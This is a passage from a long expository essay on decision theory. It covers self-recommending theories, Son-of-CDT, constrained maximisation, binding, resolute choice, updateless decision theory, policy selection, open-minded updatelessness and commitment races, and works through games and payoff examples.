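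Demski presents logical time as an aid to intuition and doesn't try to define it formally. Unlike in program games, the player doesn't submit anything for the other to read. The other's prediction depends on what he works out about agents like her, and she can't change that by deciding to cooperate. The decision theories therefore disagree as they do about Newcomb's problem, except that a CDT agent may cooperate if she suspects that she is part of the prediction. So Demski's argument doesn't replace acausal reasoning, but it suggests where the dependence between two agents' choices might come from.

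It is also unclear which decisions are similar enough to count. For Oesterheld's program, only the same code with the same input counts. A person could compare the running game with every prisoner's dilemma, with those that have the same payoffs, or only with those between players who know about logical time. A comparison is useful only if it shows how the other player will respond to cooperation, and a decision by someone who has thought less may be a poor guide to that. Demski accepts that an agent who thinks for longer always adds a little information, so any prediction made without running the whole computation can be wrong. In the running game, the prediction still has to be good enough for *r* to exceed 1/2.

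The two players might also compare the current round with different imagined rounds. One of Demski's readers asked when agents would have an incentive to use compatible notions of logical time. If one player imagines rounds full of cooperation and the other imagines rounds full of defection, tit for tat leads the first to pay and the second to keep the money. The programs that lack a shared random sequence have the same problem, but they at least follow a known rule for constructing each round.

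Deciding later is not always an advantage. In the game of chicken, a driver who predicts that the other will go straight has to swerve, so it can be better to be the driver whose decision the other predicts.

Even players who agree on the earlier rounds may learn the wrong thing from them. Demski notes that the folk theorem permits very bad outcomes here too, including almost constant defection. He describes agents that learn to predict each other from similar agents in similar situations, but consider only the payoff from their current decision. They learn to play roughly a correlated equilibrium, which in a prisoner's dilemma can only be mutual defection. To do better, they would also have to consider what other agents will learn from their choice, as a player does when she cooperates early in a long game.

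## Choosing a decision procedure once

So far, each agent has had a decision theory from the start. Suppose instead that an agent chooses a decision procedure once and must follow it in every later decision. She has to compare the available procedures using the theory she already holds. A CDT agent will adopt the procedure with the best expected effects, and an EDT agent will adopt the one whose adoption would be the best news. Either agent may adopt a procedure that differs from the theory she used to choose it.

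### Whether a theory recommends itself

A decision theory is self-recommending if it is a permissible choice of decision theory by its own standards. Pettigrew (2023) argues in *On choosing how to choose* that a theory that isn't self-recommending can't be correct.

The test needs a decision problem in which the options are ways of choosing. Suppose the agent doesn't know which decision problem she will face, but gives each possibility a probability. *Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, 2025) defines a picking strategy as a rule that selects one available act from every decision problem she might face. A strategy's payoff in each case is the payoff of the act it selects there. The agent then uses the theory under test to compare the strategies.

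Ordinary expected utility theory passes, and one of Pettigrew's examples helps show why. A patient is 40% sure that she has illness A and 60% sure that she has illness B. Medicine 1 is worth 9 to her if she has A and 3 if she has B, while medicine 2 is worth 0 if she has A and 10 if she has B. The expected values are 5.4 and 6, so the theory selects medicine 2. Now suppose there is only a 50% chance that she will face this choice at all. A strategy that selects medicine 1 here, and otherwise agrees with the theory, is worth 0.5 × (6 − 5.4) = 0.3 less to her. Every other departure from the theory also reduces a strategy's value by the shortfall in that problem multiplied by the chance of facing it. The best strategy therefore maximises expected utility in every problem. Pettigrew and colleagues prove this in general. They also prove that a strategy does strictly worse if there is a positive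 chance of facing a problem in which it departs from the theory.

Theories that give special weight to risk can favour one choice in advance and the opposite choice when the time comes. Suppose an agent has an 11% chance of getting to choose between £1 million for certain and a gamble that pays £5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. If she doesn't get the choice, she receives £1 million anyway. A strategy of taking the sure money guarantees her £1 million. A strategy of gambling gives her a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people prefer the guarantee, and some theories were designed to permit this. But if such a theory also implies that she should gamble once she has the choice, she should instruct her stockbroker to do the opposite of what she would do herself. If it implies that she should take the sure money, the reverse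 conflict arises when we change the case so that she receives nothing if she doesn't get the choice. The strategies then offer an 11% chance of £1 million or a 10% chance of £5 million, and the same people prefer the chance of £5 million.

Another failure affects the repair suggested earlier for the CDT agent who loses money to a seller of boxes. Under that repair, he would judge each option by the least favourable probabilities he considers reasonable. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent will face one of two choices, with equal probability:

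- £10 if the ball is red, or £11 if it is black and £1 otherwise
- £10 if the ball is black or yellow, or £1 if it is black and £11 otherwise

In each case, the cautious rule selects the £10 bet, because its chances are known. But always taking the £10 bet is worth £5 on average whatever the colour of the ball, and always taking the other bet is worth £6. If we apply the rule to the choice between these two strategies, it therefore selects the second, even though following the rule in each case amounts to the first. This doesn't show that the buyer was right to pay for a box, but it makes the repair less attractive.

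Pettigrew thinks failing the test is serious because, if the theory were correct, it would identify exactly the permissible choices, and using the theory would not be one of them. It would then be irrational to choose by a theory that is always right. Passing the test proves much less, since a theory that permits every act also passes. The test has an advantage over arguments that a theory loses money in a specially designed sequence of bets. A theory might make up for that loss elsewhere, and in this test the agent can weigh the cases where the theory does well against those where it does badly.

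### When the procedure changes the problem

These proofs assume that the state of the world is independent of the agent's act. The patient's illness doesn't depend on which medicine she would choose, so changing her strategy changes only what she takes. In Newcomb's problem, changing her strategy also changes what she should expect to find in box B. The results therefore don't settle whether CDT or EDT is self-recommending in such cases, which Pettigrew left open.

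CDT's recommendation depends on when the agent chooses. Suppose a pill would turn her into someone who takes one box, and the predictor hasn't yet examined her. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a CDT agent would pay up to $979,000 for the pill, because taking it causes the predictor to fill the box.

Pettigrew and colleagues don't count this against CDT in the same way as the earlier failures. The pill gives the agent a better problem to face, whereas the instructions to the stockbroker don't affect what the stockbroker will face. Pettigrew and colleagues suggest that a correct theory should recommend itself at least when choosing a strategy has no causal or evidential bearing on the problems that follow or on the value of their options. In *Choosing from a point of view*, Pettigrew (2025) worries that every theory might fail without this restriction.

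That worry is reasonable, because a predictor could give a million dollars to everyone who doesn't use UDT, and a UDT agent who knew this in time would adopt another theory. But a predictor could reward people for not using any given theory. A more informative test is whether a theory fails when the predictor's rewards depend only on what the agent would do, not on how she decides.

EDT fails by its own standard in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Before an EDT agent looks in the boxes, EDT ranks a procedure that always takes one box above EDT itself, because if she follows EDT she will take both. This happens even if she expects to update normally, keep the same values and follow her procedure without lapses. The example comes from Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), which considers only such agents. A UDT agent avoids this failure by keeping to the policy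 she preferred before looking.

Meacham gives an example in which CDT fails without a predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time within two minutes. A piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many pieces. Whatever she does about the others, accepting one more piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. If she treats her choices as independent, she therefore accepts every piece and ends with −9. A procedure that took only the first hundred pieces would have given her almost the whole apple without the penalty. This is consistent with Pettigrew's theorem because the theorem concerns a single decision from a range of possible ones, while Eve faces infinitely many decisions and the penalty depends on all of them together.

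### What a CDT agent would adopt

Oesterheld describes an agent who follows CDT and learns that he will be one of twenty players tomorrow, the other nineteen being copies of him created overnight. Each player can either give every other player $2,000 or take $5,000 for himself. The agent also receives a book on how to commit to any action by self-hypnosis. If he does nothing tonight, all twenty will defect and get $5,000 each. If he uses the book to commit to cooperating, his copies will inherit the commitment, and each player will get $38,000. Committing tonight causes the copies to cooperate, so CDT recommends it.

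Instead of making a separate commitment for every problem of this kind, an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) could adopt a general rule of doing whatever he would have committed himself to do at the time he adopted it. Some writers call this successor to CDT "Son-of-CDT." It differs from the acausal theories when the other agent's resemblance to him began before he adopted the rule, though it can look like one of them.

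Suppose a player adopts a procedure on Monday and plays the running game against a copy on Wednesday. In one version, a machine copies her on Tuesday, so the copy has whatever procedure she adopted on Monday. She therefore gets 1 if her procedure pays the copy and 0 if it refuses, so a CDT agent adopts a procedure that pays.

In the other version, the machine copied her on Sunday. On Monday, she and the copy wake in identical rooms, and each chooses a procedure. Her choice has no effect on the copy, so a CDT agent adopts a procedure of not paying copies made on Sunday, just as she would defect in a single round. The copy does the same, and both get 0. *r* is 1 in both versions, and an EDT or TDT agent would adopt a procedure of paying in both.

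Predictions follow the same pattern. Son-of-CDT takes one box if the predictor examined the agent after Monday, because the procedure she adopted affected the prediction. It takes both boxes if the predictor examined her on Sunday. In counterfactual mugging, before the coin toss, a CDT agent would only commit to paying the $100 if the predictor's model came from her later self. An EDT agent would also commit if the model came from her past self, because committing is evidence that the predictor expects her to pay. She could commit even after the coin had landed, as long as she didn't know the result.

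It isn't enough for the similarity to arise after Monday. Suppose the player and a friend take a course together after Monday and reason alike as a result. If what she adopted on Monday had no influence on the friend, Son-of-CDT gives her no reason to pay him. It also gives her no reason to cooperate with similar agents in distant parts of the universe, as Oesterheld points out.

One objection is that this approach treats equally reliable copies differently only because of when they were made. A causal decision theorist can answer that the timing matters because her choice on Monday can affect a copy made on Tuesday but not one made on Sunday. This answer is consistent, but it will persuade only someone who already agrees that dependence without causation gives no reason to act. An agent who wants a procedure that does well against anyone who reasons like her has no reason to exclude copies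 made before Monday.

The LessWrong post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* argues that the difference hardly matters for humans, because no one has predicted a person's earlier self accurately enough. This seems right for most human dealings, but the difference would matter much more to an agent whose older copies still exist.

### The game of procedures

Adopting a procedure can also affect agents who are nothing like the player, if they can see what she has adopted. Suppose each of two players chooses one of three procedures before playing the running game once:

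- **Always defect:** keep the money, whoever the other player is.
- **Always cooperate:** pay, whoever the other player is.
- **Conditional cooperation:** pay those whose procedure will pay you, and nobody else.

If both can see the other's procedure, the results are as follows, with the row player's first.

| | Always defect | Always cooperate | Conditional cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 0, 0 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |
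| **Always cooperate** | −1, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Conditional cooperation** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The table assumes that two conditional cooperators cooperate with each other. Their rule alone would also allow both to refuse, but programs can reach cooperation by searching for proofs or by simulating each other with a random chance of stopping.

Conditional cooperation never does worse than always cooperating, and it does better against a defector. Always defecting earns 1 more than conditional cooperation against someone who always cooperates, and 1 less against a conditional cooperator. A CDT agent who expects to meet one of these two opponents should therefore adopt conditional cooperation if she thinks the conditional cooperator is more likely, whether or not she believes that she and the other player reason alike.

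She may still end up with 0, because mutual defection is an equilibrium too. If both players always defect, neither gains by switching alone. But there is a case for expecting the better equilibrium, in which both cooperate conditionally. Neither player has a reason to choose always cooperating, since conditional cooperation never does worse. Once both rule it out, a player who always defects has no one left to exploit, so conditional cooperation does at least as well against both remaining procedures. This reasoning requires each player to trust the other to follow it. A superrational player can reach cooperation more directly by comparing only the cases in which both adopt the same procedure, since both ways of cooperating then give her 1 and always defecting gives her 0.

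If the procedures are hidden, a conditional cooperator has to guess what the other player will do, and her own procedure can't influence the other player's guess. For a CDT agent, always defecting is then worth 1 more than always cooperating, as in the ordinary single round. Conditional cooperation is worth the same as one of these, depending on her guess, so it can't beat always defecting. She therefore goes back to defecting, and if the other player also follows CDT, both get 0.

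Hiding the procedures doesn't change a superrational player's choice in this way, because she never relied on the other player seeing her procedure. But if both adopt conditional cooperation, the result now depends on their guesses about each other, and both will refuse if each expects the other to refuse. Always cooperating is therefore safer for someone who is certain that the other player will choose as she does. An EDT agent who is less certain can compare paying with refusing as before, and should adopt a procedure that pays if *r* is above 1/2.

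### Gauthier's constrained maximisation

People can often, but not always, tell what others are disposed to do. The philosopher David Gauthier, in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*, called people translucent in this sense. He contrasted a straightforward maximiser, who takes whatever advantage she can in each choice, with a constrained maximiser, who cooperates with those she expects to cooperate in return. In the running game, these correspond to always defecting and conditional cooperation.

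Which does better depends on how well people recognise each other. Let *t* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, and suppose everyone else always defects. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and both pay with probability *m*; otherwise neither pays. When a constrained maximiser meets a defector, she is fooled into paying with probability *e*. She then expects

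*tm* − (1 − *t*)*e*

A defector gets 2 whenever he fools a constrained maximiser, so he expects 2*te*. Constrained maximisation does better when

*m*/*e* > 1 + 1/*t*

Gauthier calculated that if half the population are constrained maximisers, they do better than defectors only if they recognise each other more than three times as often as defectors fool them. Suppose they recognise each other with probability *m* = 0.9 and defectors fool them with probability *e* = 0.2. A constrained maximiser then expects 0.35 and a defector 0.2. If only a fifth of the population are constrained maximisers, the same skill at recognition gives them 0.02 and defectors 0.08. So the disposition is useful only if enough other people have it.

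A CDT agent can accept all this, since her disposition affects how people treat her. Gauthier went further and argued that if adopting the disposition is rational, so is acting on it. The main objection is that a disposition can be useful without making every act it produces rational.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds a traveller dying in the desert. He will take her to the city only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 once they arrive, and his predictions are almost always right. She should want to be someone who pays, but once she is in the city, paying gains her nothing. Gauthier's argument implies that it is still rational for her to pay. A critic can say that paying is irrational, even though she benefited from being disposed to do it.

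The philosopher Derek Parfit gave an example where that second description seems clearly right. An armed robber threatens a man's family to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer influence him and the robber has no reason to carry them out. It was rational to take the drug, even though the wild things he does under its influence are irrational. An act therefore isn't rational just because it comes from a useful disposition, and Gauthier's inference needs further support.

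In a 1994 paper, *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier restricted his claim: an agent should carry out a plan only if she will do better by carrying it out than she would have done had she never adopted it. The traveller meets this condition, because she is alive and only $1,000 poorer. Someone whose threat has failed doesn't meet it if carrying out the threat would make her worse off. Nor does the player in counterfactual mugging once the coin has landed tails, since without a plan to pay she would have kept her $100. The restricted view therefore agrees with UDT about the hitchhiker but not about the coin. It rules out some of the odder acts, but a critic can still ask why the traveller, once at the cash machine, should care how she would have done had she never adopted the plan.

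### Binding as an excuse

Another way to defend the standard theories is to blame their bad results on the agent's inability to bind herself. Eve would have stayed in Eden if she could have bound herself to stop after a hundred pieces. In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne drew this lesson from her case. Meacham calls the principle behind their defence the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

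He distinguishes two meanings of binding. The first is willpower, the ability to make a plan and keep to it. Willpower alone wouldn't help an agent who follows EDT or CDT at every step, because she couldn't keep to a plan that conflicted with her theory. The defence therefore needs the second meaning, in which binding is an extra option that lets the agent, at each stage, choose any complete strategy and go directly to the outcome it would have produced.

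The principle helps EDT more than CDT in arguments about which theory makes people richer. Causal decision theorists can point to cases where EDT agents do worse, such as one Arntzenius proposed in 2008. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. A CDT agent ignores this, bets on the Yankees every time, and expects to gain $7 over the series. An EDT agent who hears that she will win prefers to win $2 rather than $1, and one who hears that she will lose prefers to lose $1 rather than $2. She therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and expects to lose $7.

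An EDT agent who could bind herself in advance would bet on the Yankees throughout, whatever predictions she later heard, and would take only one of the two transparent boxes. Under the Binding Principle, neither case counts against EDT. But a CDT agent still does badly in some versions of Newcomb's problem, even with every binding option. If the predictor made the prediction before she was born, nothing she binds herself to can affect it, so she takes both boxes and usually gets only $1,000.

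The principle does excuse some of CDT's other failures. Suppose a man stands halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death is waiting in whichever city a reliable predictor said he would choose. As he walks towards one, he becomes more confident that Death is there and turns back. Under CDT he can spend hours walking back and forth in the desert, though he would rather reach either city quickly. If he could bind himself to a choice, he would pick a city and go straight there.

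Meacham rejects the principle because giving someone the ability to bind herself changes her decision problem. Eve would do well if she had more options, but the theory still leads her to disaster with the options she has. Being able to bind oneself is useful, but so is being omniscient, and nobody thinks that makes a theory's bad advice to people who aren't omniscient harmless.

He accepts a weaker principle, that it would be unfair to hold a bad result against a particular theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. This doesn't excuse CDT or EDT, because other theories do avoid these results. He constructs one, called cohesive decision theory, in which the agent finds the complete strategy with the highest expected utility according to her initial beliefs and values, then performs whatever act it selects in her present situation. She does what she would have bound herself to do,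 without having to bind herself or even think about the matter beforehand.

This is close to UDT. The agent can still respond to what she has learned, because a strategy can select different acts for different states of belief, but she doesn't use her new beliefs to rank the strategies. Cohesive decision theory has causal and evidential versions, which give different answers when the dependence began before the agent existed. If a predictor examined the causes of her character before she was born, she should take one box on the evidential version and both on the causal version. The causal version is therefore similar to a Son-of-CDT that the agent adopted at the very start, and has the same limitation.

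Meacham also sketches a global version to coordinate different agents. The agent looks for the best assignment of strategies to every possible agent, and follows the strategy assigned to her. This could help agents who share a goal. But in the running game, a player who cares only about her own payoff would most prefer the assignment in which she defects and the other player cooperates. The other player would most prefer the reverse, so each would follow her own preferred assignment and both would defect. Superrational players avoid this by considering only outcomes in which they choose alike.

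Cohesive decision theory has problems of its own. Its evidential version recommends taking only one transparent box even when the agent can see that it is empty. It also recommends that an alcoholic go to a bar she likes, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even though she expects to give in once she is there. Meacham acknowledges these problems and doesn't claim to have shown that the standard theories are wrong. Even so, his argument against the Binding Principle is convincing. An agent without binding options still has to choose, and we should judge a theory partly by what it recommends to her.

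### Criterion and procedure

A causal decision theorist can accept that advice and still deny that CDT contradicts itself, by distinguishing the criterion that makes an act rational from a procedure worth adopting for making decisions. By CDT's criterion, an act is rational if it has the best expected effects. Swallowing the one-boxing pill before the prediction meets this criterion. Taking one box afterwards doesn't, so it is irrational, even though the agent was right to make herself do it.

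Philosophers call a theory self-effacing if it tells people to use some other procedure. Moral philosophers often accept this in the theories they defend. Someone might hold that the right act is the one that does the most good, and still think that people do more good by following simple rules about honesty than by calculating the effects of each lie. Self-effacement is harder to excuse in this way in Newcomb's problem, because the agent there calculates accurately and without effort, and does badly because of what she would choose. Pettigrew makes a similar point about theories that fail his test, but the later paper exempts the pill, so his argument doesn't refute CDT here.

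The commitment theory post uses the same distinction to make UDT's recommendations easier to accept. It adapts a case by the philosopher William MacAskill. The last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. The right box will cover her room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. A long-dead predictor, wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, put a bomb in the left box if it predicted she would take the right one, and put nothing there otherwise. She sees a bomb in the left box. A UDT agent willing to accept a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death to avoid the cleaning would have chosen a policy of taking the left box, so she takes it and dies.

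Many people consider this absurd. According to the post, they could accept that the commitment was worth making without calling the act rational. Decision theory would cover which choices are rational, and a separate theory of commitment would cover when people should make their future selves do something else. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, objected that this gives up the word "rational" too early. He would first want to rule out a more elegant account on which people should always do what is rational. The post's author replied that rationality might have two parts, one for choices and one for commitments.

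The distinction is useful because someone designing an agent, or deciding what kind of person to become, needs a procedure, while someone judging whether the traveller was rational to pay at the cash machine needs a criterion. But people who disagree about the criterion sometimes disagree about the procedure too. On Monday, a player who judges procedures by their effects adopts one that refuses to pay Sunday's copy, while a player who judges them as evidence adopts one that pays. Against her own copy, the second player ends up with 1 instead of 0.

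## Reopening the choice of procedure in later rounds

Few agents are bound to keep following a procedure they adopted earlier. People change their minds, and a program that can edit its own code can replace the procedure it started with. If a player can choose again in every round, a procedure helps her only if she will still want to follow it when doing so means giving something up.

### Switching after the other player has looked

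Suppose that in each round of the running game, the two players adopt procedures, read each other's, and then move. If neither can switch procedures after the reading, CDT agents have the same reason as before to adopt conditional cooperation, and both can get 1 even in a round they know is the last.

Now suppose a player can change her procedure after the other player has read it but before she moves. If the other player is about to pay, she gets 1 by keeping her procedure and 2 by switching to always defecting, so a CDT agent switches. The other player can foresee this, so reading her procedure gives him no reason to pay, and both end up with 0. The same problem arises in the last round of a repeated game. In a game of 100 rounds, backward induction starts from the last move, which no later move can punish, and here it starts from the last chance to switch. Adding a clause to the procedure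 that forbids switching doesn't help, because she can drop the clause when she switches.

Thoma (2017) uses Hume's two farmers to make the same point about promises in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*. The farmer whose corn ripens first can promise to return his neighbour's help, but if he will decide afresh once his own corn is in, the neighbour has no reason to believe him.

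Binding solves the problem, and partial binding solves part of it. Suppose each player has an independent chance *s* of being able to switch after the reading, and both adopt a procedure of paying anyone who has adopted the same one. Each then pays with probability 1 − *s* and expects 2(1 − *s*) − (1 − *s*) = 1 − *s* per round, which is 0.9 when *s* is 0.1 and zero when *s* is 1. CDT agents who can always switch may still cooperate if δ is at least 1/2, but only because they fear retaliation in later rounds, so they could cooperate just as well without seeing each other's procedures.

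An EDT agent who faces an exact copy doesn't want to switch at this point, because the copy would switch too and both would get 0. The same is true of a TDT agent. Against a less similar player, an EDT agent keeps her procedure if *r* is above 1/2, where *r* now measures how strongly her keeping her procedure correlates with the other player keeping his.

She may also have a reason to keep her procedure that concerns only herself. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that people resist temptation by treating the present choice as a test case for similar choices later, which puts them in something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their future states of mind. Suppose that in each later round the other player will pay if he correctly foresees that she will keep her procedure. She loses 1 by keeping it now. If doing so raises the chance that she keeps it in each later round by 0.25,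 and δ is 0.8, she can expect four more rounds and gains 0.25 × 4 = 1, which exactly offsets the loss. This reason disappears if the last round is known in advance, as it did in repeated counterfactual mugging.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Philosophers distinguish three ways of handling a plan that the chooser will later want to abandon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates the problem with Ulysses, who must sail past the sirens. He most wants to hear them and then go home to Ithaca, but he knows that once he hears them he will want to stay forever. A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now without asking whether he will carry it out, so he sails unrestrained and never gets home. A sophisticated chooser picks the best plan that he predicts he will carry out, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and reaches Ithaca humiliated.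 A resolute chooser makes the best plan and keeps to it, so he sails past unrestrained, hears the song and goes home.

These differences matter in the version of the running game where a coin flip determines who moves first. The best plan for two copies is again to pay in both positions.

| | Moving first | Moving second, after a payment | Average result against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | Pays | Keeps the money | 0.5 |
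| **Sophisticated** | Refuses | Keeps the money | 0 |
| **Resolute** | Pays | Pays in return | 1 |

Two naive players do better than two sophisticated ones because the first to move trusts a plan that the other is about to abandon. A sophisticated player can do better by visibly binding herself to pay in return. This earns her 1 instead of 0 whenever she moves second, so before the toss she should be willing to give up as much as 0.5 to bind herself. A resolute player doesn't need to bind herself, as long as the other player can tell that she is resolute.

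The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in a 1990 book. Its chapter *Connections* describes resolute choice as a practical solution for agents who don't rank options by expected utility and therefore make plans they later want to drop. *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (McClennen, 1993) argues similarly about groups that people who treat the rules of a shared practice as maxims to weigh again in each case have to settle for a second-best outcome.

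Resoluteness can require strange acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin will make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. She doesn't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in her account hours earlier. A sophisticated chooser foresees that by the afternoon she will have no reason to drink, so she can't form the intention and gets nothing. McClennen and Gauthier hold that a rational agent forms the intention, collects the million and drinks the toxin, though many people find drinking it after being paid absurd.

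Bermúdez (2010) objects that resolute choice looks compelling from one perspective but has to guide action from another. Before the coin lands, the player can clearly see why she should pay in return, but she has to act on that reasoning when she already has the other's money. Michael Bratman, another defender of plans, gives them less authority. He thinks a rational planner generally avoids changing a plan if she will regret the change at the end. This helps someone who keeps giving in to small temptations, but not the player here, who finishes with 2 if she keeps the money and has nothing to regret.

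Thoma raises a different difficulty. The argument for resoluteness, that deliberating resolutely serves the agent best, assumes a fixed standard of what is best. Suppose someone plans to watch one episode of a series during her coffee break, but after the first one prefers to watch another. By her preferences at that moment, the best plan would have been to watch two, so the argument gives her no reason to stop. The objection doesn't apply to the farmers or to the running game, where each player wants the same thing throughout. Counterfactual mugging is harder to classify, because the player's desire for money never changes, but if she updates on how the coin landed, she stops giving any weight to half of the cases she used to care about.

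### Why an updateless agent doesn't want to switch

A UDT agent acts much like a resolute one, for a different reason. A resolute player keeps to a plan because she made it. A UDT agent asks each time which policy was best by her prior beliefs, and the answer stays the same because neither the policies nor the prior has changed. She needs no willpower, and need never have made a plan. (McClennen raises the possibility that a resolute agent might also follow what she would have resolved if she had thought about the matter, which comes very close to UDT.)

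Giving her a chance to switch procedures does not change her choice. Suppose she moves second, her copy has paid, and she may now adopt CDT. Switching here is part of a policy of paying when she moves first and keeping the money when she moves second. That policy averages 0.5, while never switching averages 1. She still ranks never switching higher, as she would have before the coin landed.

This reasoning depends on her trusting the prior. According to *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, nobody has proved that a UDT agent would always choose to keep using UDT. The post expects an agent with a broad prior to replace UDT, because she may see that the strange possibilities in her prior lead to bad advice. An agent who never reopens the question is therefore stable only in that she keeps acting on the beliefs she happened to start with.

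### How long to think before fixing a policy

One response is to let the agent improve her beliefs a little before she commits herself. Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) makes this precise for agents who are uncertain about mathematics as well as about the world. It uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. With a total time of *n* available, the agent proceeds in three steps:

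1. Run the inductor for a much shorter time *f*(*n*), such as log(*n*), to get rough beliefs.
2. Use these beliefs to pick the policy with the highest expected payoff. A policy here is a program that takes the inductor's later beliefs as input and returns an act.
3. Run the inductor for the full time, give the resulting beliefs to the chosen policy, and perform the act it returns.

She can therefore use everything she learns, but only in the way she settled on while she knew little.

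Demski applies this to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor, so if she thinks for the full time, she can work out what the predictor did. If she waits until then to decide, she will take both boxes, because she knows what is in them. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves box B empty and she gets $1,000. If she instead fixes her policy early enough for the predictor to follow the whole selection, she picks a policy of taking only box B, the predictor fills it, and she gets $1 million. She keeps to this policy even after she calculates that box B is full, leaving the other $1,000 behind. If the predictor fills box B whenever it thinks she is at least 95% likely to take only box B, she can gain nearly $50 more on average with a policy that takes both boxes almost 5% of the time.

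He is less sure what such agents would do in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks each might cooperate with a probability slightly higher than the probability it gives to the other cooperating. If both agents add 0.05, they end up cooperating with certainty. This isn't quite an equilibrium, since in the running game a player who cooperates with probability 0.95 against such an agent still gets certain cooperation and averages 1.05, instead of the 1 it would get by always cooperating.

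The agent's behavior depends on the choice of *f*. Take a counterfactual mugging in which a digit of π replaces the coin. The agent pays if the digit is too hard to work out in the time *f*(*n*). With a slower-growing *f*, it also pays when the digit is easier, but it chooses its policy with worse beliefs and has to take less plausible possibilities seriously. In Demski's most extreme example, a designer examines an agent's code and runs it only if the agent will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never having existed. It will conclude that it should plant them only if it chooses its policy before working out that it exists.

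Demski offers no principled way to choose *f*, and describes the method as a dirty trick that solves many problems at once. The method fails on at least one problem he discusses, and it prevents the agent from continuing to think about which policy to use. In a later comment, Richard Ngo suggested adding another layer, in which even earlier beliefs decide how the early beliefs should select a policy. Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on the question, replied that extra layers protect the agent from learning too much too soon but give more power to the beliefs she held when she knew least. In his view no general solution exists, because "too early" just means that she hasn't yet learned enough and "too late" that she has learned too much. She could choose the right time only if she already knew which information she would want to respond to.

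### Revising the prior

Bad early beliefs can also omit an important possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), consider agents who fix a policy and later conceive of a possibility they hadn't thought of. A closed-minded agent keeps following her original policy. An open-minded agent works out what prior she should have had at the start if she had thought of the new possibility. She then follows the policy that is best by that prior, among those consistent with what she has already done. She still doesn't update in the ordinary way, because she doesn't raise or lower the new possibility's probability in light of what she has seen.

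Their example is the game of chicken, here with the earlier payoffs: −10 each for a crash, 1 for going straight alone and −1 for swerving alone. Alice faces a driver who predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. If her policy is to go straight whatever he does, his best reply is to swerve, and she gets 1. If her policy is to swerve when he goes straight, he goes straight and she gets −1. So she adopts the policy of always going straight.

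Alice then sees the other driver go straight, which she had thought impossible, and she realizes that some drivers might be crazy and go straight whatever they predict. Suppose her prior should have given this probability *p*. Always going straight was then worth (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 1 − 11*p*, and swerving was worth −1, so she should switch to swerving if *p* is above 2/11, or about 18%. (In the original example the threshold is 1/10, because getting her way is worth only 0 to Alice.) If she thinks the two kinds of driver should have started out equally likely, she swerves. A closed-minded Alice crashes, and so does an open-minded Alice who puts *p* at 5%, even though a driver who wasn't crazy and had correctly predicted her policy would already have swerved.

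Open-mindedness can also be exploited. A sane driver can foresee that going straight will make Alice think of crazy drivers and swerve, so he goes straight. She then gets −1, where a closed-minded Alice would have got 1. Macé and colleagues define another version of the theory in which the agent ignores new possibilities whenever responding to them would let someone exploit her, but they prefer the exploitable version. Under her revised prior, Alice expects −4.5 if she goes straight to avoid exploitation, compared with −1 if she swerves.

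The theory doesn't specify what the revised prior should be. One proposal, called reverse Bayesianism, is that discovering new possibilities should leave the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged. This doesn't give a probability for the new possibility, which Alice needs. Critics also point out that discovering a possibility can be evidence about the old ones.

An agent might also revise her prior after thinking harder about how to choose priors. According to a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, this was part of the original idea. The post gives the example of designers who know exactly what an AI system should value and want it to use their own prior, but have only narrowed that prior down to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster. They would want the system to find out which prior is theirs and use it from then on, instead of acting forever on an even mixture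 of the two. The post argues that people are in the same position with respect to their own priors. This seems a strong reason to leave some way of reopening the choice, but other agents may respond to an agent's willingness to reconsider, as the sane driver does with Alice.

### Commitment races

If other agents can exploit someone who is willing to reconsider, she may want to give up that willingness before they notice it. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes where this can lead when everyone reasons in the same way. Kokotajlo calls agents who care only about the expected consequences of their acts both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they give in to any credible threat unless they are worried about their reputation. The first to commit therefore controls what the others do. An agent counts as second if she learned of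 the other's commitment before making her own, regardless of when the two commitments were made.

In chicken, suppose each driver can either commit to going straight before learning anything about the other, or wait. A driver who waits and finds that the other has committed will swerve. If both wait, suppose they toss a coin to decide who swerves, so each averages a payoff of 0.

| | The other commits | The other waits |
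|---|---|---|
| **Commit** | −10, −10 | 1, −1 |
| **Wait** | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

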